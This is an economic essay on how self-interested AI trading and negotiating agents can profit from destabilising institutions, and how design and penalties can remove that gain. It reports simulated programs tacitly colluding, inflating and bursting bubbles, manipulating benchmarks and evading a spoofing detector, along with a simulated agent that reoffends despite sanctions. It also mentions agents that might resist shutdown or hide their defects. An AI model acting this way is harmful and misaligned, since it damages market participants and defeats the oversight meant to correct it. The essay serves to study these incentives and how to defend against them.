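# When self-interested AI agents gain from unstable institutions, and how institutions can remove the gain

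## When an AI agent gains from disorder

An actor has an incentive to destabilise an institution when it expects to earn more from the institution's failure than from its survival. Economists have long studied such incentives in people, such as speculators who bet against a currency and help to push it down, or insured owners who grow careless about fire. Firms now also hand trading, purchasing and negotiation to AI agents, which are programs that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Some of these agents have profit as their goal, and they may come to gain from a market crash or a captured vote even if nobody intended it. Whether they do depends on a few quantities, most of which are as easy to write down for software as for people.

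### Exploiting an institution and destabilising it

Here, an institution means a lasting set of rules and enforcers that many people rely on, such as a stock market, a central bank, a court or a government. *Economic Performance through Time*, by the economic historian Douglass North (1993), gives a similar definition. It describes institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings, made up of formal rules, informal norms and the enforcement of both. North used the word only for the rules and called the players organisations, so a central bank would count as an organisation. The wider definition is more useful for studying what fails, because a currency peg ends on the day the central bank stops defending it. North also observed that people form piratical organisations where the rules reward piracy, and the same reasoning applies to the software that people build.

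A self-interested agent chooses actions by their effect on its own payoff, whether that payoff was set by its deployer (the person or firm that puts it to work) or arose in training. It acts on its own ranking of states of the world. According to the lecture notes *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* from the University of British Columbia, such an agent need not wish harm on others or care only about its own benefit. For example, a charity's fundraising program that maximises donations is a self-interested agent.

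An agent exploits an institution when it takes value through the institution's rules while the institution keeps running, and destabilises it when it makes the institution's failure or disorder more likely. An exploiter usually benefits from the institution's survival. For example, two pricing programs that hold petrol above the competitive price keep profiting only if drivers come back, whereas a fund that has bet on a devaluation does not depend on repeat business. A regulator can respond to exploitation by fixing the rule that allows it, but a destabiliser's profit often arises in a market that the failing institution does not control. The two categories can overlap, because exploitation on a large enough scale weakens an institution, and an exploiter that expects the institution to fail has a strong reason to take what is left.

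Institutions can also break down even when all their users would prefer them to hold. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) presents as a game between two users of a computer network. Each user can run software that slows down when the network is congested, or a defective version that does not. If both run the correct version, each waits 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each waits 3. If only one runs the defective version, that user does not wait and the other waits 4. Each user waits less with the defective version whatever the other does (0 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 4), so both choose it and wait 3 milliseconds.

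Perfectly rational players will still defect if they know how many rounds they will play, but they can sustain cooperation if the game is endless or its end is uncertain. Suppose each user cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Defecting saves 1 millisecond today but adds 2 milliseconds of delay in every later round, so cooperation holds if each user values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Neither user has bet on congestion, so banning such bets would not help the network.

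### How a program acquires a payoff

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Q-learning is a simple form of it. The program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

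The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose the estimate for selling heavily in a nervous market is 4. The program sells, earns 6, and lands in a situation whose best action it values at 10. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the estimate rises to 5.1. If heavy selling keeps earning more than the alternatives, the program will settle on it, even though its code contains no concept of a crash. The Bank of England had this possibility in mind when it warned in 2025 that trading models might learn to profit from market stress.

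A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. Its goal is often a single sentence. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction sets an amount and a rough deadline but leaves open which ways of making the money are off limits.

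To profit from disorder, the agent also needs a position that gains from it. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for, say, 100, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Before fees, the seller makes 40 if the price has dropped to 60 and loses 50 if it has risen to 150. Put options (the right to sell at a price fixed in the contract) and credit default swaps (contracts that pay if a borrower fails to repay) also gain from bad news, and the buyer can lose no more than the price of the contract. Most such bets are harmless, and many are useful because they let people insure themselves and bring bad news into prices sooner. They become a problem when the holder can also affect the outcome.

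### The payoff condition

Causing disorder pays when

(rise in the probability of disorder) × (payoff in disorder − payoff in calm) > cost of the act + expected penalty

Suppose an agent receives 100 if disorder comes and 10 if calm holds, and can give up 0.5 to raise the probability of disorder from 1% to 3%. If it doesn't act, its expected payoff is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If it acts, its expected payoff is 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 10 − 0.5 = 12.2, a net gain of 1.3.

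This agent hardly looks like a saboteur, because disorder follows its act in only three cases out of 100, and in one of those it would have occurred anyway. An investigator who works backwards from the disorder therefore has little chance of proving that the agent caused it.

The expected penalty is roughly the probability of punishment times its size. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters as much as a sure loss of $100. If the agent above faces a 20% chance of detection, a penalty above 6.5 deters it, since 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3. If detection drops to 1%, the penalty must exceed 130, which is more than the agent could earn from the disorder.

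The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders may have ordinary motives but differ from other people in their costs and benefits. The account suits software well because an agent can meet Becker's condition without any hostile purpose.

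Evidence about how people respond to punishment applies less well to AI agents. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. A program that maximises average profit weighs the two equally, so a 20% chance of losing 6.5 affects its choices as much as a 2% chance of losing 65. Most people do not treat money this way. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that few would give up a sure payment of nearly a million for an even chance of two million or nothing.

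Two more of Stigler's points apply especially to destabilisers. First, if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief may as well take five thousand. Similarly, a regulator who punishes nudging a price as harshly as wrecking a market removes the reason to stop at the nudge. Second, an exploiter who repeats a trick ten times, with a 20% chance of detection each time, has an 89% chance of getting caught at least once. A destabiliser may need to act only once, and Stigler noted that rising odds of capture push offenders towards rare attempts at very large sums.

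### Patience

The calculation so far covers a single period, but an agent that earns an income through an institution also loses the later years of that income if the institution fails. The continuation value is the discounted value of those future gains. With a discount factor of 0.95, each year counts for 95% of the year before, and an income of 10 a year, starting now, is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth 50. At a factor of 0.9, the income is worth exactly 100, so a one-off gain of 100 from wrecking the institution tempts only agents with a lower factor, who are less patient.

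These values replace the calm payoff of 10 in the payoff condition. The impatient agent still gains 0.02 × (100 − 50) − 0.5 = 0.5 from the act. The patient agent gets more from calm than from disorder, so it would spend up to 2 to lower the risk of disorder by two percentage points. The same contract on a collapse therefore gives the impatient agent a reason to destabilise the institution and the patient agent a reason to defend it. Mancur Olson's contrast between settled rulers and roving bandits rests on similar reasoning.

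Doubt about the institution's survival has the same effect as impatience. If the patient agent thinks the institution has a 90% chance of surviving each year, whatever the agent does, its effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Its income is then worth about 69, which is less than the gain of 100. An institution that looks fragile can therefore lose the support of agents that would have protected a sound one.

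Human patience depends partly on temperament, but an engineer sets a Q-learning program's patience by choosing the number γ, often for reasons unrelated to institutions. A firm that plans to trade for decades may run a program whose reward stops at the end of each day.

### Five quantities a design can change

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a mechanism as a specification of the actions each agent can take and how those actions lead to outcomes. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding less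 than the item is worth to them, and the auctioneer does not have to trust them to bid honestly.

A designer can work on five quantities in the payoff condition. For the agent with the net gain of 1.3, the last column below shows how far each quantity would have to move, with the others held fixed, for the act to stop producing a net gain.

| Quantity | Meaning | Change that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
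| Exposure | What the agent receives if disorder comes | Below 35, instead of 100 |
| Influence | How far the agent can raise the probability of disorder | Below about 0.56 percentage points, instead of 2 |
| Stake | What the agent loses if the institution fails | Above 65, instead of nothing |
| Horizon | How far ahead the agent counts its gains | A discount factor above about 0.87, if calm brings 10 every year |
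| Expected penalty | Chance of punishment times its size | Above 1.3, for instance 6.5 at 20% detection |

In practice, nobody observes these numbers precisely, and the rise in probability is the hardest to estimate. The quantities also interact, because an agent can cancel its stake by betting on the fall. A supervisor who checks only the stake, not the agent's net position, may therefore wrongly conclude that there is no danger.

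A small trader that can shift the odds of a crash by only a hundredth of a percentage point has no reason to spend 0.5 on doing so. But Hadfield and Koh note that firms may run copies of the same agent, whose errors don't cancel out. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. If a thousand copies learn from their pooled results, their combined influence is what matters.

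### The objection that AI agents have no self-interest

All of this assumes that incentives work on AI agents, which the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes incentive design as using an agent's self-interest, for example by offering it a share of the profits or threatening it with a fine. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise. A fine or a prison sentence won't deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. Making an agent value these things could backfire, because an agent with its own finances to protect has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom may resist shutdown. Kolt adds that the harm often comes from incompetence, which incentives don't fix.

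Kolt finds "only limited (though growing) evidence" that current agents pursue self-interest. More recently, *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most deployed systems lack lasting preferences about themselves, and that language models often keep no memory between calls unless developers build it in. A system that did have a strong drive to preserve itself might hide its defects to keep its authority.

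The objection applies to penalties much more than to gains. If robots maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise, then a program whose objective is trading profit will maximise that profit, including the payoff from a short position. A profit objective set by a deployer is therefore enough to meet the payoff condition, even if the agent does not want the money for itself or want anything at all.

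The objection does show that the program's reward includes the gain from disorder but not the fine. The gain enters the reward through the account balance within seconds, while the fine reaches the firm's lawyers two years later. Suppose the act yields a gain of 1.3, the penalty is 10 and the chance of detection is 20%. The owner bears an expected penalty of 2 and so loses 0.7 on average. The program's reward still rises by 1.3, so the program goes ahead.

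Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that legal sanctions can deter the agent itself. Agents pursuing a task already work around obstacles and respond to disincentives, and a sanction is one more disincentive. Their argument depends heavily on two conditions, that the sanction actually hinders the agent's goal and that the agent learns of it while operating. The evidence that language models have stable goals is also mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which the models behaved like textbook maximisers of expected utility, but also other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable.

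A simulated town shows what happens when the provisos fail. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes ten characters run on a Grok language model that could intimidate, punch, steal and set fires. In the study where victims could report a crime from anywhere, one character, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same character's next crime was one hour of game time.

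Part of the explanation is that the expected penalty for a crime was smaller than the gain. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, so an agent weighing gains against losses would have kept offending unless reporting rose above 38%. Anchor, however, does not seem to have weighed points this way. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. A points penalty does not deter an agent whose goal leaves points out. In an earlier study, switching off the effects of the points had made no clear difference to crime.

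The other nine characters committed 11 crimes when signed records made proof certain and 28 when proof depended on witnesses, which suggests that some of them did respond to the difference in proof. Their prompts also told them how certain proof was, so that statement alone may have led to fewer crimes. The test covers one model and a few short runs, and two of the researchers had designed the protocol they were testing.

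### When the penalty has to fall on the owner

A penalty on an agent therefore fails when the agent's objective does not include the penalty, or when the agent does not last long enough to bear it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that deterrence across instances is difficult because each new agent starts from scratch. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the directors of an indebted firm close it and reopen under a new name.

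Copies of an agent are also hard to deter, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and give her assets to Betty. A sanction works only if it affects all the copies that share a goal.

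In these cases the penalty has to fall on the owner, who sets the program's objective and can understand a court order. An owner facing a fine can build it into the program's reward, cap the program's positions or switch it off. Owners can also see more of what the program does than regulators can. A firm that logs every order its program places might detect nearly every instance of the act. If detection is certain, deducting just over 1.3 from the reward has the same effect as a public fine of 6.5.

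But holding owners liable does not always work. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner may be abroad, dead or insolvent, and argue that even a careful and solvent owner often cannot foresee what an agent will do. Hadfield and Koh add that few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers whether the agent's sponsor, an insurer or collateral posted by the agent should cover the losses if a trading agent causes a market crash that costs billions. It recommends relying on the sponsor at first and moving towards insurance and collateral as the field matures.

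Collateral does help when owners are insolvent, because the money is set aside before the harm occurs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund whose value capped the owner's liability. But because of the cap, further damage costs the agent nothing once the fund is gone, just as Stigler's thief faces no extra penalty for stealing more. And no plausible deposit would cover a crash that costs billions.

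For harm on that scale, it is better to reduce exposure or influence beforehand. In the simulated town, a rule that refused the four criminal actions blocked 124 attempts over eight runs, and no crime took place. That rule worked because a program could recognise the forbidden actions by name, whereas a sell order that starts a crash looks like any other sell order.

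## Trading agents that learn to inflate and burst bubbles

In a bubble, an asset's price rises above its true worth and later falls back. A trader who knows the true worth can sell, which pushes the price back down. But if other investors are about to buy, the same trader may earn more by buying first and selling to them later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), a working paper by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes a simulated market in which trading programs learned to do this together without exchanging messages. This is the clearest experimental case so far of software that profits from disorder it has caused. The programs need no short position or insurance contract beforehand, because they profit by reselling shares they bought as the price rose.

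### Feeding a trend

The reasoning behind the trade is decades older than AI traders. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) showed that rational speculators can destabilize a market when some investors are positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Speculators may then gain by buying ahead of these followers. If the speculators' early purchases set off the trend, adding more forward-looking speculators can make prices more volatile. Economists had previously presumed that rational speculators calm a market by trading against less informed investors.

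Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a form that is easy to put numbers into. Suppose a share is worth 100, and speculators learn a day before everyone else that good news has raised its worth to 110. Feedback traders will buy tomorrow in proportion to today's rise. Other investors sell in proportion to the gap between price and worth. Let f stand for the strength of the first response divided by the strength of the second. The price then goes to

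100 + 10 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.5, that price is 120. If the price rises by 10 today, from 100 to 110, enough followers will buy to keep tomorrow's price 5 above the share's worth of 110, so speculators will pay 115 today. But a rise of 15 attracts more followers, enough to keep tomorrow's price 7.5 above that worth, so speculators will pay 117.5. This continues until today's price reaches 120. Without the speculators, the price would have stayed at 100 today and risen to 110 tomorrow.

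The followers buy at 120 a share that will return 110 on average, so they lose an average of 10 to whoever sells to them. In this version, speculators gain by selling short at 120. They make nothing by buying early, because they all compete and the price jumps to 120 at once. Arnold and Brunner point out that one can also read this gain as compensation for risk, since the share might turn out to be worth more than 110.

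They also show that the result depends on timing. If there is one more trading day before the payoff and the followers respond only to the latest rise, speculators take the price straight to 110, where it stays. Without speculators, the price in that market overshoots to 115 on the last day. So informed speculation can steady a price or unsettle it, depending on the pattern of the followers' trades.

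### A few large speculators

In De Long's model no speculator is big enough to steer the price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji instead assume an oligopoly of a few informed speculators, each of whose orders moves the market. These speculators trade with positive-feedback investors, who follow trends, and with arbitrageurs, who have a limited capacity to bet against mispricing. In the planning paper the speculators buy aggressively at the same time, wait for the positive-feedback investors to follow, and then unwind together. They can also create what the paper calls a negative bubble. They push a share's price below its worth by selling, wait for the positive-feedback investors to sell too, and buy back at the low price.

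The invented figures below follow one such trade by two speculators who hold ten shares each at the peak.

| Day | Price | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None. The speculators learn that the share is worth 110 |
| 1 | 112 | The speculators buy 20 shares from the arbitrageurs, who then reach their limit |
| 2 | 125 | The followers buy 20 shares from the speculators, the only sellers left |
| 3 | 108 | The price breaks, and the followers sell 20 shares to the arbitrageurs |
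| 4 | 110 | None. The price settles at the share's worth |

The speculators make 13 a share, or 260 in all. The followers lose 17 a share, or 340 in all. The other 80 that the followers lose goes to the arbitrageurs, who sold at 112 and bought back at 108. On day 1 the speculators knowingly paid 2 more than each share was worth, which was a mistake unless someone would later pay even more.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulated trading programs that converged on a pattern of trading that inflated and then deflated prices. When an asset's true value rose, the programs pushed its price above the new value, then wound down their positions until the price returned to that value. In the slides for his talk, Goldstein calls this last stage a "crash-like reversal". Prices became more volatile than the news justified, and the market became more fragile.

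The speculators' purchases give them both the exposure and the influence described in the payoff condition. The speculators also need the market to open again next week, which makes them exploiters of it as well. But each round of profit requires disorder, so their interest in the market's survival gives them no reason to keep it calm.

### How a price can enforce a deal

Two human traders planning such a trade would have to communicate, which leaves evidence. The programs coordinated through the price instead. Their method is easier to follow in an earlier study by the same three economists, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), which does not involve bubbles. Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the informed speculators in a model market with reinforcement-learning programs. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who pay little attention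 to news, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value.

Informed traders reduce each other's profits by trading heavily. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112, and every share either one buys raises the price they both pay by 1. If each maximizes only its own profit today, each buys 4, the price rises to 108 and each earns 16. If each buys 3, the price stops at 106 and each earns 18. But then either could buy a fourth share and earn 20, leaving the other with 15.

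A price-trigger strategy removes that temptation. Each trader buys 3 shares as long as the price ends at 106 or below, and switches to 4 in later rounds if the price ends higher, so neither has to see the other's orders. Buying the fourth share gains a trader 2 today but costs it 2 in every round after the switch, so no trader comes out ahead by doing so if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

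This requires a market where noise traders have fairly little effect on the price. The fourth share moves the price by only 1. If noise traders usually move it by 0.1, a price of 107 is a reliable sign of cheating, but if they usually move it by 5, that price is useless as evidence. Dou and colleagues find price triggers where noise is low and the long-term investors make up a large part of the market.

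The programs also earned more than competitive profits where noise was high, because a flaw in how they learned led them to trade less aggressively. Suppose a Q-learning program values heavy buying at 5 and light buying at 4, then loses 20 on heavy buying through bad luck. With a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving future rewards aside, its estimate for heavy buying drops to 2.5. The program then buys lightly, and once it has stopped experimenting, it never tries heavy buying again to correct the estimate. Good luck does not do the same lasting damage, because the program repeats an overvalued action and the estimate comes down. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Goldstein calls it "artificial stupidity", and told Fortune (2025) that with either mechanism the programs end up trading less aggressively and gain from it in the long run.

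Goldstein reports no collusion at medium noise levels, which fall between these two cases. Where traders did collude, prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. The small example shows the same effect, since competing traders close 8 points of the 12-point gap between price and worth and colluding traders close only 6.

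This collusion exploits everyone else only by giving them somewhat worse prices. A shared bubble does more harm but is much harder to sustain.

### Two obstacles to a shared bubble

Dou and colleagues name two obstacles that ordinary collusion faces to a lesser degree. One is time inconsistency, which means a plan looks good to everyone at the start but not when it is time to carry it out. In the table, the two speculators sell together at 125. If one sold its ten shares slightly earlier, it might get 133, adding 80 to its profit of 130 and leaving the other with a collapsing price.

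If the punishment for cheating is that the two never share a bubble again, the cheat loses 130 in each later round. A speculator will then wait its turn if it values the next bubble at least 38% as much as this one. If one bubble grows until selling early adds 800, while later bubbles remain ordinary, that threshold rises to 86%. The agreement is therefore most likely to fail when the most money is at stake, because the gain from selling early grows with the bubble while the punishment stays the same.

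The other obstacle is that one speculator may leave the expensive purchases on day 1 to its partner. The price then reaches perhaps 106, few followers notice, and no bubble forms. Dou and colleagues observe that deviations are hard to punish in this situation. A plausible reason is that the partner's obvious punishment is to dump shares, which does little harm to a cheat who holds no overpriced shares.

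The programs got past both obstacles with what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein explains that these resemble the simple trigger, but that a more complex trade takes more to sustain. Under such a rule, for example, speculators might hold if the first day's price is 112 and sell together if it then reaches 125, while any other price would end their cooperation on this bubble and several later ones. A speculator that skips the first purchase is then punished by losing a series of bubbles, even though the current one never formed.

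A higher discount factor makes the speculators more patient, which helps sustain their scheme because their future income comes from the next bubble. In the earlier case, by contrast, patience gave an agent with an income to protect a reason to defend the institution. A regulator who asked trading firms to give their programs longer horizons could make this problem worse.

### Learning that reacts and learning that plans

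The programs in the collusion study used a basic form of Q-learning, which Goldstein calls reactive because it responds only to past outcomes. In the bubble study, the speculators had an explicit planning module and could work out how today's orders would change the situation they would face tomorrow. Goldstein calls this version "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning". In the price path he shows, the reactive programs did not produce the same amplified rise and fall.

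Basic Q-learning takes later rewards into account, but the program and its partner must first find the whole sequence by chance. If two programs each choose at random among buying, holding and selling on three successive days, they will both hit on the right sequence once in 729 attempts on average. Every failed attempt teaches them that buying above an asset's worth loses money. A program that can predict how followers react to a rise does not have to find the sequence by chance, because it can calculate that a loss of 2 a share today leads to a gain of 15 above the share's worth tomorrow.

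So the ability to plan, which makes an agent more useful to its owner, also lets it make money in a way that simpler software would probably have missed. Neither version contains an instruction to manipulate anything. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, made a similar point in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). When he and his colleagues let algorithms set the prices of an asset, the algorithms typically settled on prices that were not fully competitive. Their behavior was easy to describe but very difficult to predict or explain, which makes it hard to judge in advance whether a new market rule will help.

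### From the simulation to a real market

Researchers who study human traders in a laboratory must ask whether people would behave the same way with their own money at stake. Goldstein argues that this concern hardly arises with algorithms, because they do not distinguish a laboratory from a market. He adds that simulation may be the only practical way to study the question, since theorists have no worked-out notion of equilibrium for large learning programs and outsiders do not know which trading firms run which algorithms.

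The argument is right about the subjects of the experiment, but it leaves open whether the simulated market resembles a real one. Although a Q-learning program may well be the same in both, it learned its strategy against followers who respond to price rises by a fixed rule, arbitrageurs with a known limit, and a small, stable set of rivals. Real followers stop following after losing money a few times. New speculators arrive when they see a profit, and a trigger that disciplines two or three traders may not discipline twenty. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) notes that most of this research, including the collusion study by Dou and colleagues, relies on simple Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table that can cover only a small number of situations.

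Trading firms would also have difficulty training such programs. Goldstein counts it as an advantage that researchers can repeat these experiments at almost no cost, but a firm cannot do that in a live market. If a program needed 10,000 bubbles to learn the trade and the market produced one a week, training would take 192 years. The firm would have to train its program in a simulator and guess how its rivals would behave. In the studies, the programs were trained together. For the danger in practice, the most important question is probably whether programs trained separately by different firms would fall into the same pattern when they met. The danger is greater if many firms buy the same program from one supplier.

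Language models weaken the objection about training time, because they have already read about bubbles before they start trading. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied language-model agents trading an asset with a fundamental value of 14, and analysed their written reasoning in periods when the price was higher. The agents often knew that the price was too high but bought anyway, expecting to sell in time. Different prompts could make the bubbles larger or smaller. Any single trader can ride a bubble like this, and doing so falls short of jointly building one and enforcing the plan, but it is part of what such a plan requires, and these agents could do it without training. Goldstein's argument about validity is also less safe for language models, since they can infer from their prompts that a market is artificial.

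Together, the two studies by Dou and colleagues show that the incentive exists and that agents using ordinary learning methods can learn to act on it. They are weak evidence of how often agents would do so in a market with real competitors.

### How far programs already trade on their own

Software has placed a large part of all orders for years, mostly by following instructions that people wrote. Programs that develop their own strategies are rarer, and the evidence about them is patchy. According to an earlier version of the collusion paper, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. An order type governs how a trade is executed, which is a much narrower job than deciding what to buy. Oninvest's *Collusion of robots* cites research firm Coalition Greenwich's finding that about 15% of traders at investment firms use AI in their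 trading and roughly another quarter planned to start within a year. "Use AI" can mean anything from a chatbot that summarises the news to a program with its own account.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that in late 2026 traders did not expect autonomous agents to replace them soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but a few days later the investment commentator Joachim Klement also wrote, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (2026), that AI-driven investing did not yet have a major share of market activity.

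Adaptive trading programs are further along in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told the Atlanta Fed conference that such programs are already active on Kalshi and Polymarket, and that some generate new trading models as they run. He gave the example of bets on which words an official will say at a press conference. Bettors put too much money on words they had heard of, so betting against every listed word was profitable. According to Kedrosky, such opportunities disappear about as quickly as they appear. If so, the programs are competing their profits away, which is the opposite of what the simulations predict.

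Kedrosky also described a simulation in which prices began to move in step and one crisis followed another once AI programs had about 6% of the market, or even less. These programs watch the whole market at once and respond to one another. The work is exploratory, but if the threshold is anywhere near that low, a small market share is less reassuring than Klement's remark suggests.

### What takes away the profit

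The speculators' profit comes from followers, and the planning paper finds that the programs converge on destabilising strategies when feedback trading is strong. In the older model, the overshoot shrinks quickly as feedback trading weakens. When f is 0.8, news worth 10 sends the price to 150, an overshoot of 40. The overshoot falls to 10 when f is 0.5 and to 1.1 when f is 0.1, which is too little to justify the risk and the trading costs.

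Regulators cannot set f directly, and two current developments may be raising it by adding followers. Foucault expects trading firms to use AI to extract more information from market data, and a program that treats recent prices as information about an asset's value may well buy after a rise. Kedrosky pointed to financial videos on social media, which, by an estimate he cited, supply about half of the financial information that people under 35 get. Algorithms promote videos that already attract attention, and AI now generates some of them.

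More capital for arbitrage raises the denominator of the ratio f. If twice as many investors stand ready to sell an overpriced share, f falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the overshoot from 10 to 3.3. In the table, the speculators could charge 125 on day 2 only because the arbitrageurs could not sell any more shares. If the arbitrageurs could have sold another 20 shares at 113, the speculators' profit would have shrunk from 260 to 20. At 111, the speculators would have lost money and had no reason to start.

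That capital tends to be scarce when arbitrageurs need it most. The arbitrageurs in the table end with a gain of 80, but on day 2 they have a paper loss of 260, and a nervous lender could force them to buy back their shares at the peak. Lenders who allow for temporary losses help prevent this. A ban on short selling has the opposite effect during an upward bubble, because it removes the people who would have sold into it.

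Institutions have fewer options for changing the conditions that allow coordination. Adding noise would obscure the price signals that a trigger depends on, but in the collusion study high noise led to collusion by another route, and noisy prices are harmful in themselves. Penalties are difficult to apply because regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, and these programs can coordinate without either.

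A firm can also change what its program learns. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023), reinforcement-learning traders that experienced more bubbles in training did more to suppress later ones. The simulator created those bubbles and ended them at a fixed time, so the traders, unlike the planning programs, had no chance to learn that creating one is profitable. Training on bubbles is therefore not a safeguard in itself, and a firm that does it has to check whether its program earned its reward by trading against the bubbles or by inflating them.

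## Trading agents that learn to manipulate prices and benchmarks

A shared bubble needs several speculators who keep to a common plan, but a single trader can profit from moving a price if it also holds contracts whose payout depends on that price. Researchers have tested whether a program that only maximises profit will discover this, or other ways of distorting prices, without being told that manipulation exists. The answer matters for the law because some rules against manipulation depend on the trader's intent.

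### A loss on the trades and a larger gain on the contracts

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as a reference price for oil, that determines how much the parties to a contract owe each other. Many benchmarks are based on very little trading. Some exchange-rate benchmarks use only two minutes of trades from a single venue. The contracts that settle on a benchmark are often far larger in volume than the trades used to calculate it.

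Suppose a share is worth 100, and every 1,000 shares an agent buys during the benchmark window raise the price by 1 and the benchmark by 0.40. The benchmark moves less because it averages over other trades too. The agent holds contracts that pay 10,000 for each point the benchmark rises. After the window, the price returns to 100, and the agent sells its shares at that price.

| Shares bought | Loss on the shares | Gain on the contracts | Net gain |
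|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 6,000 | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |

The loss grows with the square of the number of shares bought, while the gain grows only in proportion to that number, so the agent does best by buying 4,000 shares.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) describes an early simulation of this trade. One trader, the manipulator, had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, and many other traders had no interest in it. In some versions the manipulator followed a simple rule, and in others it learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more from its outside holdings. Including that gain, the traders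 as a group came out ahead, at the expense of people with the opposite exposure to the benchmark, who need not have traded in the market at all. In the first row of the table, the sellers of the shares gain 500, the agent gains 3,500, and the agent's counterparties lose 4,000.

A learner should find this trade more easily than a bubble. In the example, the first share it buys adds about 4 to the value of its contracts and costs almost nothing, so even a random purchase tends to earn a reward. A bubble pays only after a sequence of correct moves. But the researchers gave the manipulator its outside holdings, so their result doesn't show whether a program that can choose its own contracts would build such a position first.

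A benchmark's administrator can reduce the gain from manipulation. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) treats a benchmark as an estimate made from the trades or reports of people who profit from the result. A manipulator may split a large trade into many small ones, which gives it more influence if every trade counts equally. Weighting trades by volume removes that advantage.

Including more trading in the benchmark reduces the profit from manipulation more than proportionally. If the window covered ten times as much trading, buying 1,000 shares would move the benchmark by only 0.04. The agent's best purchase would fall to 400 shares, and its best profit would fall from 8,000 to 80. Similar reasoning applies to bets on events outside markets, except that the holder influences the event instead of the price.

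### Spoofing as an instruction and as a discovery

Moving a benchmark this way takes real purchases, whereas spoofing uses offers that the trader plans to withdraw. An exchange's order book lists the current offers to buy and sell, and traders use it to predict where the price will go. A spoofer that wants to sell posts a large buy order slightly below the highest current bid. Other traders take the order as a sign of demand and buy, and the spoofer sells to them, then cancels the large order.

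In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman studied how a spoofer might hide from a detector. They wrote a spoofing strategy by hand and trained a neural network to make its orders resemble those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. A second network learned to tell the spoofer's orders from the market maker's. In each of three rounds, the rewritten orders escaped the existing detector almost every time, but the detector caught them every time once it was retrained.

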